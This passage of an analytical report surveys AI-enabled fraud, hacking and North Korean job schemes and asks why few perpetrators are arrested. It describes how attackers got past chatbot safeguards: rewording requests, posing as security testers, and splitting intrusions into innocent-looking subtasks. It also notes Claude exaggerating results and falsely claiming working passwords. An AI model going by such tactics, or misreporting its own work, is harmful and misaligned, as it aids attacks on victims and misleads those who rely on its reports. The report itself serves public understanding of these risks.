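| Kowloon Bay romance ring, Hong Kong | HK$34 million | Fake photographs, videos and video calls | 14 charged |
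| Taichung ring, Taiwan | NT$200 million | Deepfakes | Four indicted |
| Michael Smith, United States | $8 million | Songs | 18 months in prison |
| Scam accounts in OpenAI's February 2026 report | – | Chatbot output | Banned only, as far as is known |

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million. He was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, according to Fortune (2024). A senior police officer said everyone on the call except the victim was fake. The scammers had used video and audio of the executives from YouTube to imitate their voices, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

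The supposed finance chief spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. Police concluded that his speech was a deepfake video, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. If the scammers had prepared it in advance, a short call would have left less time for questions they could not answer with a recording. They also sent WhatsApp messages and emails to make the story more convincing. On this report's scale, the fake video was central to the fraud because it overcame the employee's suspicion.

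The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week. Police learned of the theft on 29 January and had arrested nobody by early February. Dezeen reported that there were still no arrests after Arup came forward as the victim that May, and none appears to have been made public since.

No arrests are known, which is a little surprising because the five Hong Kong accounts should have given police five names to start with. The holders may have used stolen identities or left the city, or police may have arrested some of them without announcing a link to Arup. Even with the names, investigators would have had to follow the money quickly. In a later investment fraud, one victim paid more than HK$10 million into ten accounts, and money was then moved from those to another 106, according to The Standard's *Joint cross-border operation dismantles $200m investment scam ring, 69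 arrested*. Police intercepted about HK$4.7 million and arrested 69 people for money laundering.

Hong Kong's security chief, Chris Tang, told legislators in 2024 that there had been three deepfake video scams in the city since the previous year, and that police had solved one. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024) reports that the solved case was the loan fraud, in which a local gang allegedly applied to finance companies under stolen identities. The gang allegedly took about a thousandth of what Arup lost. The Arup fraud was presumably one of the two unsolved cases.

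### Two romance rings in Hong Kong

Police had more success against gangs with offices in the city. In October 2024 they raided an industrial building in Hung Hom and arrested 27 people, including alleged core members of a syndicate that had operated for more than a year, according to RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024). The swindlers allegedly swapped their faces for those of attractive women on video calls, then persuaded men to invest in cryptocurrency. Lo, in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*, reported victims in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore.

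The gang allegedly recruited six university graduates to build fake trading platforms, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. The people who dealt with victims could earn up to HK$10,000 a month, and some made HK$100,000, according to VnExpress' *Hong Kong romance scam targets Asian men with deepfake videos, swindles $46M*. No trial result appears to be public, so the allegations remain unproven.

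In January 2025, police arrested 31 people in connection with a separate ring in Kowloon Bay, among them a footballer from the Hong Kong Premier League. By 10 February 2026, prosecutors had charged 14, including the alleged mastermind. The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam* describes HK$34 million as recovered money. 凌 (2026), in *Deepfake詐騙集團案｜再多9人被控 至今14人被起訴 周三提堂*, gives that amount as the loss and reports that police seized over HK$10 million in suspected proceeds. 凌's account seems more likely.

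The group allegedly divided the work much as in the table of roles. Some members invented glamorous women for dating sites, giving them expensive watches, golf and dinners with cryptocurrency investors. Others, both men and women, learned to play these women from written guides. Under the guides, recruits were to ask about a target's job, family and personality before asking about income and investments, according to Sing Tao Headline's *深偽騙局｜詐騙集團誘海外投資虛幣呃3400萬 警再落案起訴9人明天提堂* (2026). Recruits then taught the target to buy cryptocurrency and recommended a fake platform promising returns of over 50 per cent in six months.

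Criminal groups abroad ran the platforms. Police believe these groups sent the Hong Kong gang 40 to 50 per cent of each victim's money and kept the rest, which would be roughly HK$17 million to HK$20 million of the reported loss. The mastermind allegedly converted part of the local share into cash to pay his staff. Even if all 14 defendants were convicted, the people abroad who allegedly kept at least half of the money would still be unpunished.

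None of the 14 defendants had entered a plea when they came before a magistrate on 11 February. The magistrate adjourned the case to 29 April so that prosecutors could prepare to move it to a higher court (王, 2026, *深偽騙局｜詐騙集團誘海外投資虛幣呃3400萬 9人被控串謀欺詐等罪 准保釋4月再訊*). Some were in custody and others on bail. No verdict appears to be public.

In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors indicted four alleged members of a Taichung ring accused of using deepfakes to defraud at least 55 Chinese nationals, according to Focus Taiwan's *4 indicted in Taichung for scamming Chinese out of NT$200m* (2026). The victims and the accused again lived in different places, but a local court could try the accused.

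Courts in China have sentenced 63 people over a romance fraud with no reported use of AI. A livestreamer posed as a rich, divorced factory owner, and a 58-year-old man sent her gifts worth more than 920,000 yuan in five months. After her arrest she said her company had trained her to play the part, and police traced the organiser from there, according to Eastmoney's *批量包装“完美恋人”诱导打赏 婚恋型诈骗团伙63人获刑* (2026). The livestreamer used her own face, which made her much easier to find than someone using a fake one. It also helped that she and the victim were in the same country.

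### Michael Smith's streaming fraud

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, set up thousands of fake listener accounts and had bots play his songs billions of times. Streaming services paid him more than $8 million in royalties. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to give up almost $8.1 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

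Smith used AI to avoid the services' fraud checks. A sudden jump in plays for one song can alert the services to fraud, so he needed many songs. "We need to get a TON of songs fast", he wrote to alleged accomplices. From about 2018 he worked with the head of an AI music company, who at one point supplied thousands of songs a week.

In April 2023, Smith's music received 81 million plays through YouTube Music's family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. If his bots had spread those plays evenly over, say, 200,000 songs, each would have had only about 400 that month. Smith began the scheme in 2017, before he had the AI songs, and he could perhaps have bought cheap recordings from human musicians. But the AI was central to the scheme at this size, because he would have struggled to get hundreds of thousands of such recordings.

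Prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy alone, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Prosecutors then asked for at least 46 months, the probation office recommended 24, and Smith asked for probation, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Man makes $8m using bots to stream his AI-generated music*.

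Smith argued that no artist had lost much because the losses were spread so widely. Prosecutors replied that the fake plays reduced the value of every real one. Both are probably right. Spreading the losses thinly also makes a fraud harder to notice, because a musician whose royalties fall by a few cents has no reason to call the police.

Releasing AI-made songs is legal, so the charges covered only the fake listeners. US Attorney Jamie McDonald blamed Smith's use of "super intelligence technology" (her office's term for AI), but the published sentencing details don't include any extra time for it.

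Smith was easier to reach than the people who robbed Arup because he lived in the United States and the royalties had to end up with him. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), the indictment, accuses him of buying the songs from a "coconspirator", and prosecutors say he also enlisted people in the United States and abroad to register fake accounts. It does not appear to be public whether any of these people faces charges.

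### Scam networks that OpenAI banned

In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to romance scammers and to people who posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. These users combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Reuters mentions no arrests, so they count as "banned only" unless police have acted without announcing it.

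Fake law firms often target people who have already lost money to a scam by offering to recover it. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International. In one scheme, the fraudsters posed as staff of the FBI centre that takes fraud complaints. The fake lawyers in the OpenAI case may have been doing something similar, though Reuters does not describe their method.

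An AI provider that recognises a scam script could spot the fraud before anyone has paid, whereas a bank normally sees only the payment. But a friendly message to a stranger looks the same whether or not the sender intends to defraud them, and the provider may never learn which bank account the victim used. To build a case, investigators would have to connect the chat records to a payment, which is difficult if nobody reports both to the police.

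### The scale of AI fraud and the ordinary charge rate

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It logged 22,364 of them, about 2 per cent of more than a million complaints in all, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). These complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.877 billion total.

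The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But more of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where victims tend to lose large sums, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, or about 71 per cent, against 41 per cent of losses from all complaints.

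The bureau says its AI figures may be too low. A victim who never notices that a face was fake will not mention AI in the complaint. Some victims may instead blame AI for the work of a skilled human liar, but missing a fake is probably more common, because fakes are designed to go unnoticed.

Criminals still steal much larger sums through older methods. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier by email, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. The Arup theft was a more elaborate version of this fraud. Some of the emails may have been written with AI, but a criminal can write a convincing payment request without it.

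The FBI figures count complaints, so they don't show how often these frauds lead to charges. Charges are rare for fraud in general. In England and Wales, roughly one recorded fraud in a hundred, or fewer, has led to a charge in recent years, depending on which reports are counted. Because most ordinary frauds go unpunished, an unpunished deepfake fraud is not good evidence that AI prevented the police from catching the perpetrator.

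The ordinary rate may be too pessimistic for a case like Arup's, because police are likely to put more effort into a theft of HK$200 million than into a fake concert ticket. It would be fairer to compare frauds of similar size with and without AI, but no official figures appear to allow this.

### Why organisers are hard to reach

Victims often cannot prove that a fraudster used AI. A parent who sends money after a call that sounds like their child crying may have no recording, only a memory of the voice. The cloned-voice election call in New Hampshire was easier to examine because it was a recorded message sent to many voters. None of the convictions described above depended on the cloned voice of a relative or an executive.

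Prosecutors can usually charge fraud without that proof, so the lack of a recording probably harms the statistics more than the criminal cases. Investigators can still lose a lead, since they won't know to ask a voice-cloning company which customer made the clip.

Speed is a more serious obstacle. A bank can freeze money only while it is still in the account, and a victim may take days to realise what has happened. Cryptocurrency makes that delay more damaging, because a carrier can send it abroad in minutes. The Hong Kong student forwarded victims' cash as bitcoin, on instructions from people not named in the charges.

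Some organisers also have protection where they live. Large scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar hold workers behind guarded walls, and police in other countries can't raid them without local help. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia in eastern Myanmar that it accused of leasing land to scam compounds and providing their security. Foreign police are unlikely to get the militia's help in making arrests there.

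Courts elsewhere can still punish people who supply the compounds with workers. In August 2026, Hong Kong's appeal court upheld a 56-month sentence for a local man who lured five people to compounds in the two countries with offers of well-paid jobs, according to Caixin's *港男诱骗5人到诈骗园区 上诉庭驳回减刑维持判囚56个月* (2026). He masterminded the trafficking, which doesn't mean he ran a compound. The workers he recruited could have ended up typing messages to victims, like the apparent captives in the Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned.

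## Hacking and extortion by criminals

Unlike a fraudster, who needs somewhere to receive the money, a hacker can copy a company's data without opening a bank account or meeting anyone, so police may have only technical traces to follow. They have still arrested several people who allegedly used a chatbot to write malware or break into a company's systems. Other attackers are known only from reports by AI providers and security firms, which describe the attacks but don't identify who carried them out.

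### Attackers whom police arrested

A dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Suspect | What the AI did | How police found the suspect | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryuki Hayashi, 25, Japan | Supplied parts of a ransomware program | Probably through another investigation | Three years in prison, suspended |
| Four security specialists, China | Improved their ransomware | Examination of the victim's servers | Arrested in 2023 |
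| Three boys aged 14 to 16, Japan | Helped with a program that took out phone contracts | – | Arrested in February 2025 |
| Boy of 17, Japan | Helped write a program that copied customer records | – | Arrested in December 2025 |
| Boy in his mid-teens, Japan | Helped write a program that cancelled customers' accounts | Communication records | Arrested in 2026 |

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hayashi, who was unemployed, made ransomware in March 2023 by combining material from free chatbots, according to The Japan Times (2024). He told police he wanted to "earn easy money". Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he reworded his requests until the chatbots complied, and that he finished the code in under six hours.

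The Mainichi's *Man accused of using generative AI to create virus in Japan 1st* calls the warrant for the virus, a piece of ransomware, a "fresh" one, which suggests that police had already arrested him for something else. Protos reports that he had also bought SIM cards by impersonating other people. The ransomware has no known victims, and if police found it while investigating the SIM cards, it did not lead them to him.

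The Tokyo District Court convicted Hayashi in October 2024. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports a sentence of three years, suspended for four, so he can stay out of prison if he commits no further crime in those four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. Making a computer virus carries at most three in Japan, so they presumably took the SIM cards into account too. The Japanese offence covers making a virus even if nobody releases it, so prosecutors didn't have to identify a victim.

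On 20 November 2023, a company in Hangzhou, China, told police that ransomware had disabled its systems and that the attackers wanted 20,000 tether (about $20,000 in cryptocurrency), according to Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023). Police examined the servers and extracted the malicious program. Within 11 days they had arrested two people in Inner Mongolia and two in Beijing.

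All four suspects had cybersecurity qualifications and had worked for large technology companies, according to Pandaily's *Hangzhou Cracks Major Ransomware Case*. They could probably have written the ransomware without ChatGPT, which Feng notes is not officially available in China. The arrests came quickly, so police probably did not wait for records from OpenAI. No verdict appears to be public.

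The three Japanese boys allegedly bought other people's login details from someone they had met on the messaging app Telegram. Their program used the details to log into the phone company Rakuten Mobile's system and take out contracts in the customers' names. According to The Jordan Times' *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), they sold at least 2,500 contracts for about 7.5 million yen, roughly $50,000. The Japan Times (2025) reported that they admitted the allegations, and that one said he had wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated crime.

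The 17-year-old, from Osaka, allegedly took about 7.25 million membership records from the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he admitted it and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that police had arrested him the month before in a separate credit card fraud case. As with Hayashi, police already knew of him from another alleged offence, though it is unclear whether that case led them to the hack.

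In the most recent of these cases, a boy allegedly closed other people's accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, on 4 November 2025. He cancelled 46,812 accounts, according to the Jiji Press version of *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, and the company briefly had to suspend the service. He switched network addresses about 30 times to get around the company's blocks. The company went to the police that month, and they identified him from communication records, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026).

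Japanese police send most cases against minors to a family court, which hears them in private and normally withholds the child's name. The public may never learn how the cases against these five boys ended.

### Attackers known only from a company's report

In 2025 Anthropic closed the accounts of an extortionist known as GTG-2002, who had attacked at least 17 organisations, including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacker used Claude Code to find vulnerable networks, steal passwords, sort the stolen data and write ransom notes. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin and threatened to publish the data.

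To get past Claude's safeguards, the attacker claimed to be a security tester working under contract. Anthropic illustrates this with reconstructed instructions, which include a request for replies in Russian. That is weak evidence of where the attacker lives, since the instructions are a reconstruction and people speak Russian in many countries. If the attacker lives in Russia, the United States would have little chance of getting them extradited.

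The same report describes a ransomware seller whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004 and places in the United Kingdom. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, charging $400 to $1,200 per package, and had allegedly built the software with Claude. The seller advertised the software as being for education and research only. Anthropic closed the account but does not mention telling the British police.

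A British court could convict the seller without proof that anyone had used the ransomware, because the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make or supply tools intending them to be used for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years. In late January 2025, police seized Nulled, one of the forums, in an international operation less than two weeks after the seller's first known advertisement. If the seller already had an account there, investigators may hold registration data that could identify the seller.

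In February 2026, the security firm Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT, to break into Mexican government bodies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer records, over roughly a month from December 2025. Some of the bodies disputed that anyone had breached their systems. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but Gambit could not identify the attacker.

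There appears to be no public report of an arrest for GTG-2002, GTG-5004 or the Mexican break-ins. All three count as "banned only", like almost all of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse.

### Why police caught some and not others

Whether hackers are arrested seems to depend most on where they live. In the four arrests with a known victim, the suspects lived in the same country as the company they allegedly attacked. The Tokyo police could get records about the boy arrested in the Bandai Channel case from Japanese companies under Japanese law. GTG-2002 attacked organisations in several countries, so investigators in any one of them may depend on slow requests to foreign governments.

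Location doesn't fully explain who is held to account. GTG-5004 apparently lives in a country with a specialised cybercrime police force and a law that fits the alleged conduct, but no victim seems to have gone to the police. The kits sold on a forum may have harmed people who don't know where the ransomware came from, or the seller may have had few customers. Hayashi had no known victim either, but he had apparently given police another reason to investigate him.

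Skill at hiding doesn't fully explain which attackers were caught. Police found the Bandai Channel boy even though he had tried to disguise his connection, and they found the Chinese suspects even though they were professionals. GTG-2002 may be better at hiding, but nobody outside the investigation can tell, because an attacker may also remain free when police lack time or jurisdiction.

There is even less evidence that boasting gets hackers caught. One of the Rakuten boys wanted attention, but it isn't known whether anything he posted helped the police. GTG-5004 advertised openly on several forums, with video demonstrations, and is not known to have been arrested. Posts can help investigators if they contain a real name, a reused alias or a familiar voice, but an advertisement from a throwaway account is much less useful.

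These comparisons rest on five arrests and three unsolved cases, and the two sets come from different sources. Police usually announce a case after an arrest, while Anthropic learns of the AI use first and may never learn who the perpetrator was. If a hack is never solved, nobody may ever notice that the attacker used a chatbot, so the Japanese police may be missing many more such attackers than the arrests suggest.

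### Whether AI brings in careless beginners

Chatbots may let people attack computers without first learning how. If so, some of them will presumably make mistakes that an experienced hacker would avoid, and police should find them more easily. Hayashi seems to be an example. He thought he "could do anything" with AI, but he is not known to have made any money from his ransomware, and he was also involved in a much cruder crime.

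The other suspects fit the description of a beginner less well. The four in China were specialists. The Bandai Channel boy had been learning to program since about the fourth year of elementary school, and he found the weakness in the service himself by studying its data traffic. ChatGPT then helped him write a program to exploit it.

GTG-5004, a malware seller who has not been caught, may be the clearest example of a beginner in these cases. Anthropic says the seller seemed unable to write encryption or fix complicated faults without Claude. But it based this on the seller's requests, and a competent programmer may also let Claude write everything to save time. Anthropic's report describes another malware developer, a Russian speaker, who relied heavily on Claude despite knowing well how Windows works.

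GTG-2002 wasn't necessarily a beginner either. OODA Loop quoted Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, using the case to explain how one sophisticated attacker can now do work that used to take a team of them. People with "few technical skills" can now carry out complex operations too, according to the report's summary. The shift from teams to lone attackers could make arrests harder, because someone who works alone with an AI agent has no accomplices who might be arrested and give evidence.

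Teenagers were already getting caught for hacking before ChatGPT. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2015 that the average age of suspects in its cybercrime investigations was 17. The youth of the Japanese suspects is therefore not good evidence that AI has changed who gets caught. A proper test would compare arrest rates for beginners and experts, with and without AI, but no such figures appear to exist.

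The available cases make the suggestion plausible for some offenders but do not prove it as a general rule. Police would be unwise to rely on it, since a beginner can also ask a chatbot how to avoid the usual mistakes.

### No known conviction for a hack run by an AI agent

In the five cases that led to arrests, the AI helped to write or improve a program, and people allegedly did the rest. GTG-2002 used Claude Code for much more, including working inside victims' networks and choosing which data to take. No court appears to have convicted anyone of a hack that an AI agent mainly carried out on their orders.

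Existing law probably allows prosecution. Prosecutors can charge the break-in itself, as they do with other crimes that involve AI, and the orders to the agent may be good evidence of intent. GTG-2002 kept standing instructions for Claude in a file, including the false story about security testing. That file would give prosecutors much of their case if they had a defendant, but none is publicly known so far.

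It is also still early for prosecutions. Police announced the virus charge against Hayashi about 14 months after he wrote his program, and the verdict came five months later. The Mexican break-ins ended only in early 2026. Any of the unsolved cases could also have a sealed indictment, which American prosecutors can use to keep a charge secret until an arrest.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

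A company can sue hackers without waiting for a prosecutor. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. The members allegedly collected API keys that Microsoft's customers had left exposed online and used them to access the company's version of OpenAI's models. Some built tools to get around the safeguards, others sold access, and the buyers made images. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

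American courts let a plaintiff sue unknown people as "John Does" and add their names later. Until then, the plaintiff can ask the judge for permission to demand records from other companies, much as an investigator would. Microsoft based its suit partly on the federal anti-hacking law, which allows civil claims as well as prosecutions, and on a law against organised crime. It asked for damages and an order to stop the network.

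Most of the suspects seemed to live abroad, so Microsoft also had to explain why a Virginia court should hear the case. One of its arguments was that the network used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that companies in Virginia manage those endings.

The judge issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to 19 December, and the seizure order was public by 10 January. Criminal investigations rarely produce visible results in three weeks. But a judge can grant these orders before the defendants have answered, so they don't establish that the accusations are true.

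In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The claims against them are unproven. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect but kept the right to bring them again.

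The lawsuit also set members of the network against each other. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes emails in which suspected members blamed one another, and chatter in which people guessed who the unnamed defendants were. Some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Such emails may give investigators useful leads, though suspects have an obvious motive to blame others.

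Microsoft called the reaction evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The reaction suggests that the members were worried, but it is weaker evidence that they stopped. Anyone with more stolen keys could start again under a new web address, and Microsoft has not published figures on whether they did.

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and elsewhere. No arrest, criminal charge or final judgment appears to be public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a chronology of the company's operations, records the seizure in this case but no arrests. This report classifies the four named defendants as "sued". Even if Microsoft wins damages, it will have trouble collecting them from someone in Iran.

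Other operations in the same chronology led to criminal cases. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 web addresses from Fake ONNX, a business that sold kits for stealing passwords. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to between two and three years in prison. In September 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized 338 addresses from RaccoonO365, a similar business that had begun offering an AI-powered service. Arrests in Nigeria followed that December, but it is unclear whether those arrested had worked on the AI service.

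In both cases, the authorities where suspects lived were willing to act. Storm-2139's alleged members are spread across at least six countries, so several police forces would have to act. The Iranian authorities are unlikely to help an American company, but the British police could arrest a suspect in the UK without an extradition request if they thought Microsoft's evidence was good enough.

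## State-backed hackers and North Korean workers hired under false names

Government hackers are harder to bring to court than most criminals because the police best placed to arrest them answer to the same government. This is also true of the IT workers North Korea uses to earn foreign salaries, but those workers need helpers in the countries where they find jobs, and the police there can arrest the helpers.

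### The espionage campaign run with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that attackers used Claude Code to target roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

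The attackers had built software that divided a break-in into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tested stolen passwords. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

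Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign still counts as misuse by people, because they chose the targets and approved the important decisions, including which data to take.

Some security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could make a model cooperate so reliably when other users get refusals and invented answers. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, so companies could not search their own logs for the group.

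Anthropic's findings partly support Tentler. Claude often exaggerated its results, said it had working passwords when it didn't, and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check what it told them. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but any hacker who runs an automated scanner leaves most of the individual operations to software. Better evidence of Claude's importance is that it wrote attack code for weaknesses it had found and sorted stolen files by intelligence value, which an ordinary scanner can't do.

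The attribution to China is harder to assess because the 2025 report doesn't give the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the company's original wording. It also warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, since AI now lets individuals do work that used to take a well-funded team. Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. If it suspected a state largely for that reason, that reason is now weaker, though the company may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

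No government appears to have publicly named, sanctioned or charged anyone over the campaign. The only known consequence so far is that the attackers lost their accounts.

### Other state accounts that providers have closed

OpenAI and Microsoft had announced a similar, smaller action in February 2024. They closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. These groups had mostly used the models for modest tasks such as research, translation and fixing code.

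Microsoft connects the Russian group, Forest Blizzard, to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. American prosecutors indicted officers of that unit in 2018, but the unit evidently kept operating and later used ChatGPT.

Closing accounts doesn't seem to have kept the North Korean group out either. A year later, OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) reported banning accounts whose methods were consistent with those of the same group, known as Emerald Sleet or Kimsuky. In another case, OpenAI banned Korean-speaking users who were developing malware. Their language and working hours fitted what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it couldn't independently confirm the link.

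Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a much more ambitious Russian operation by a group it calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine's government, armed forces or drone suppliers. It changed hotel Wi-Fi settings so that guests' devices connected to its own servers, where it had prepared malware for them. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it.

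Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that the US government has connected Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic published one operator's online handle but no real name.

The same report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic evidently knew a great deal about the two students, and police with access to Chinese university records could probably have found them quickly.

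It is less clear whom the operators worked for. Their automated tools collected the kind of military and political material a state intelligence service would want, but they focused their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. If those victims complained, Chinese police would have the power and a reason to arrest the operators, unless the authorities were protecting them. Anthropic banned the accounts and reports no arrests.

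### What charges and sanctions can do from a distance

American officials can indict a hacker they can't arrest, which makes foreign travel riskier. They can also impose sanctions, which freeze any property within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Many foreign banks avoid sanctioned people to protect their own access to dollars.

These measures probably matter little to an intelligence officer who is paid at home, has no savings abroad and needs official permission to travel. They may matter more to a private contractor who wants foreign customers, or to a student who might want to work or travel abroad. Public exposure could also make a hacker less useful for secret work, though his employer may not mind and may even see it as a mark of success.

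Much Chinese state hacking now goes through such contractors. In August 2026, the US Justice Department named the Chinese company Nanjing Xinjiuwei as the operator of two hacking platforms and seized web addresses the platforms used. The company's clients allegedly included China's civilian intelligence agency and military. According to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, the hackers had been breaking into sensitive networks since at least 2018. The Chinese embassy said that it was unfamiliar with the details, that China opposes all cyberattacks, and that the United States uses the subject to smear China.

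State-backed hackers are rarely arrested abroad. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, at a Milan airport at the United States' request. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking universities and stealing COVID-19 research in 2020 and 2021 on the orders of Chinese intelligence. His lawyer said the police had the wrong man. AI played no part in the alleged hacking, which took place before ChatGPT existed.

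Prosecutors kept the charges against Xu secret until after his arrest, so he had no public warning to stay at home. Governments that want to arrest a hacker abroad therefore have a reason not to name him, but they need to publish what they know if they want to embarrass a rival state or warn potential victims. Because charges can be kept secret, someone connected to GTG-1002 could already face a sealed indictment.

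### How the North Korean job scheme works

North Korea sends IT workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, where they apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. There are thousands of them, according to Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*). The aim is usually to earn salaries for the North Korean state, which international sanctions have cut off from most foreign income.

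Most of the names and addresses that North Korean workers give employers belong to real people, according to an FBI notice described in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). The workers then use AI to make these identities believable. An August 2025 Anthropic report describes them using Claude to invent careers and project histories and to look up cultural references. It illustrates this with simulated requests, including one in which the user asks what country the name "Isabella Martinez" comes from.

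OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who tried to automate job applications with scripts that tailored a résumé to each job advertisement. They also asked ChatGPT for answers to coding tests and, during interviews, to the interviewer's questions. Some researched software that feeds substitute video into a live call, which could help them get past a recruiter's identity check.

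Once a worker has the job, the employer normally posts a laptop to the address on the application. The scheme therefore needs a helper in the target country to receive the laptop, plug it in and install software or a small device that lets the worker control it from abroad. The employer then sees a computer connecting from an American home. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm. OpenAI's users wrote messages to recruit Americans for this work, asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the United States, and had ChatGPT help write programs that move the mouse automatically.

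The worker then has to do the job, or at least appear to. About 80 per cent of the Claude use that Anthropic examined was consistent with people already employed. They asked for help with ordinary programming and messages to colleagues. In one simulated example, a user asks what a colleague means by "we had our first picnic of the season".

The employer pays the wages into an account that a helper or the worker controls, and the money may pass through a shell company before it leaves the country. North Korea's government takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of what the workers earn, according to Help Net Security.

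### Whether the workers need AI

Anthropic says these workers appeared unable to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude, yet kept their jobs. If so, AI has removed a limit on the scheme, because North Korea no longer has to train its computer workers for years at elite universities.

The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the workers depend completely on AI. As with the ransomware seller GTG-5004, Anthropic judged their skill only from their requests. The simulated requests about email software and picnics suggest gaps in knowledge, but they may come from the weakest workers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many people it studied.

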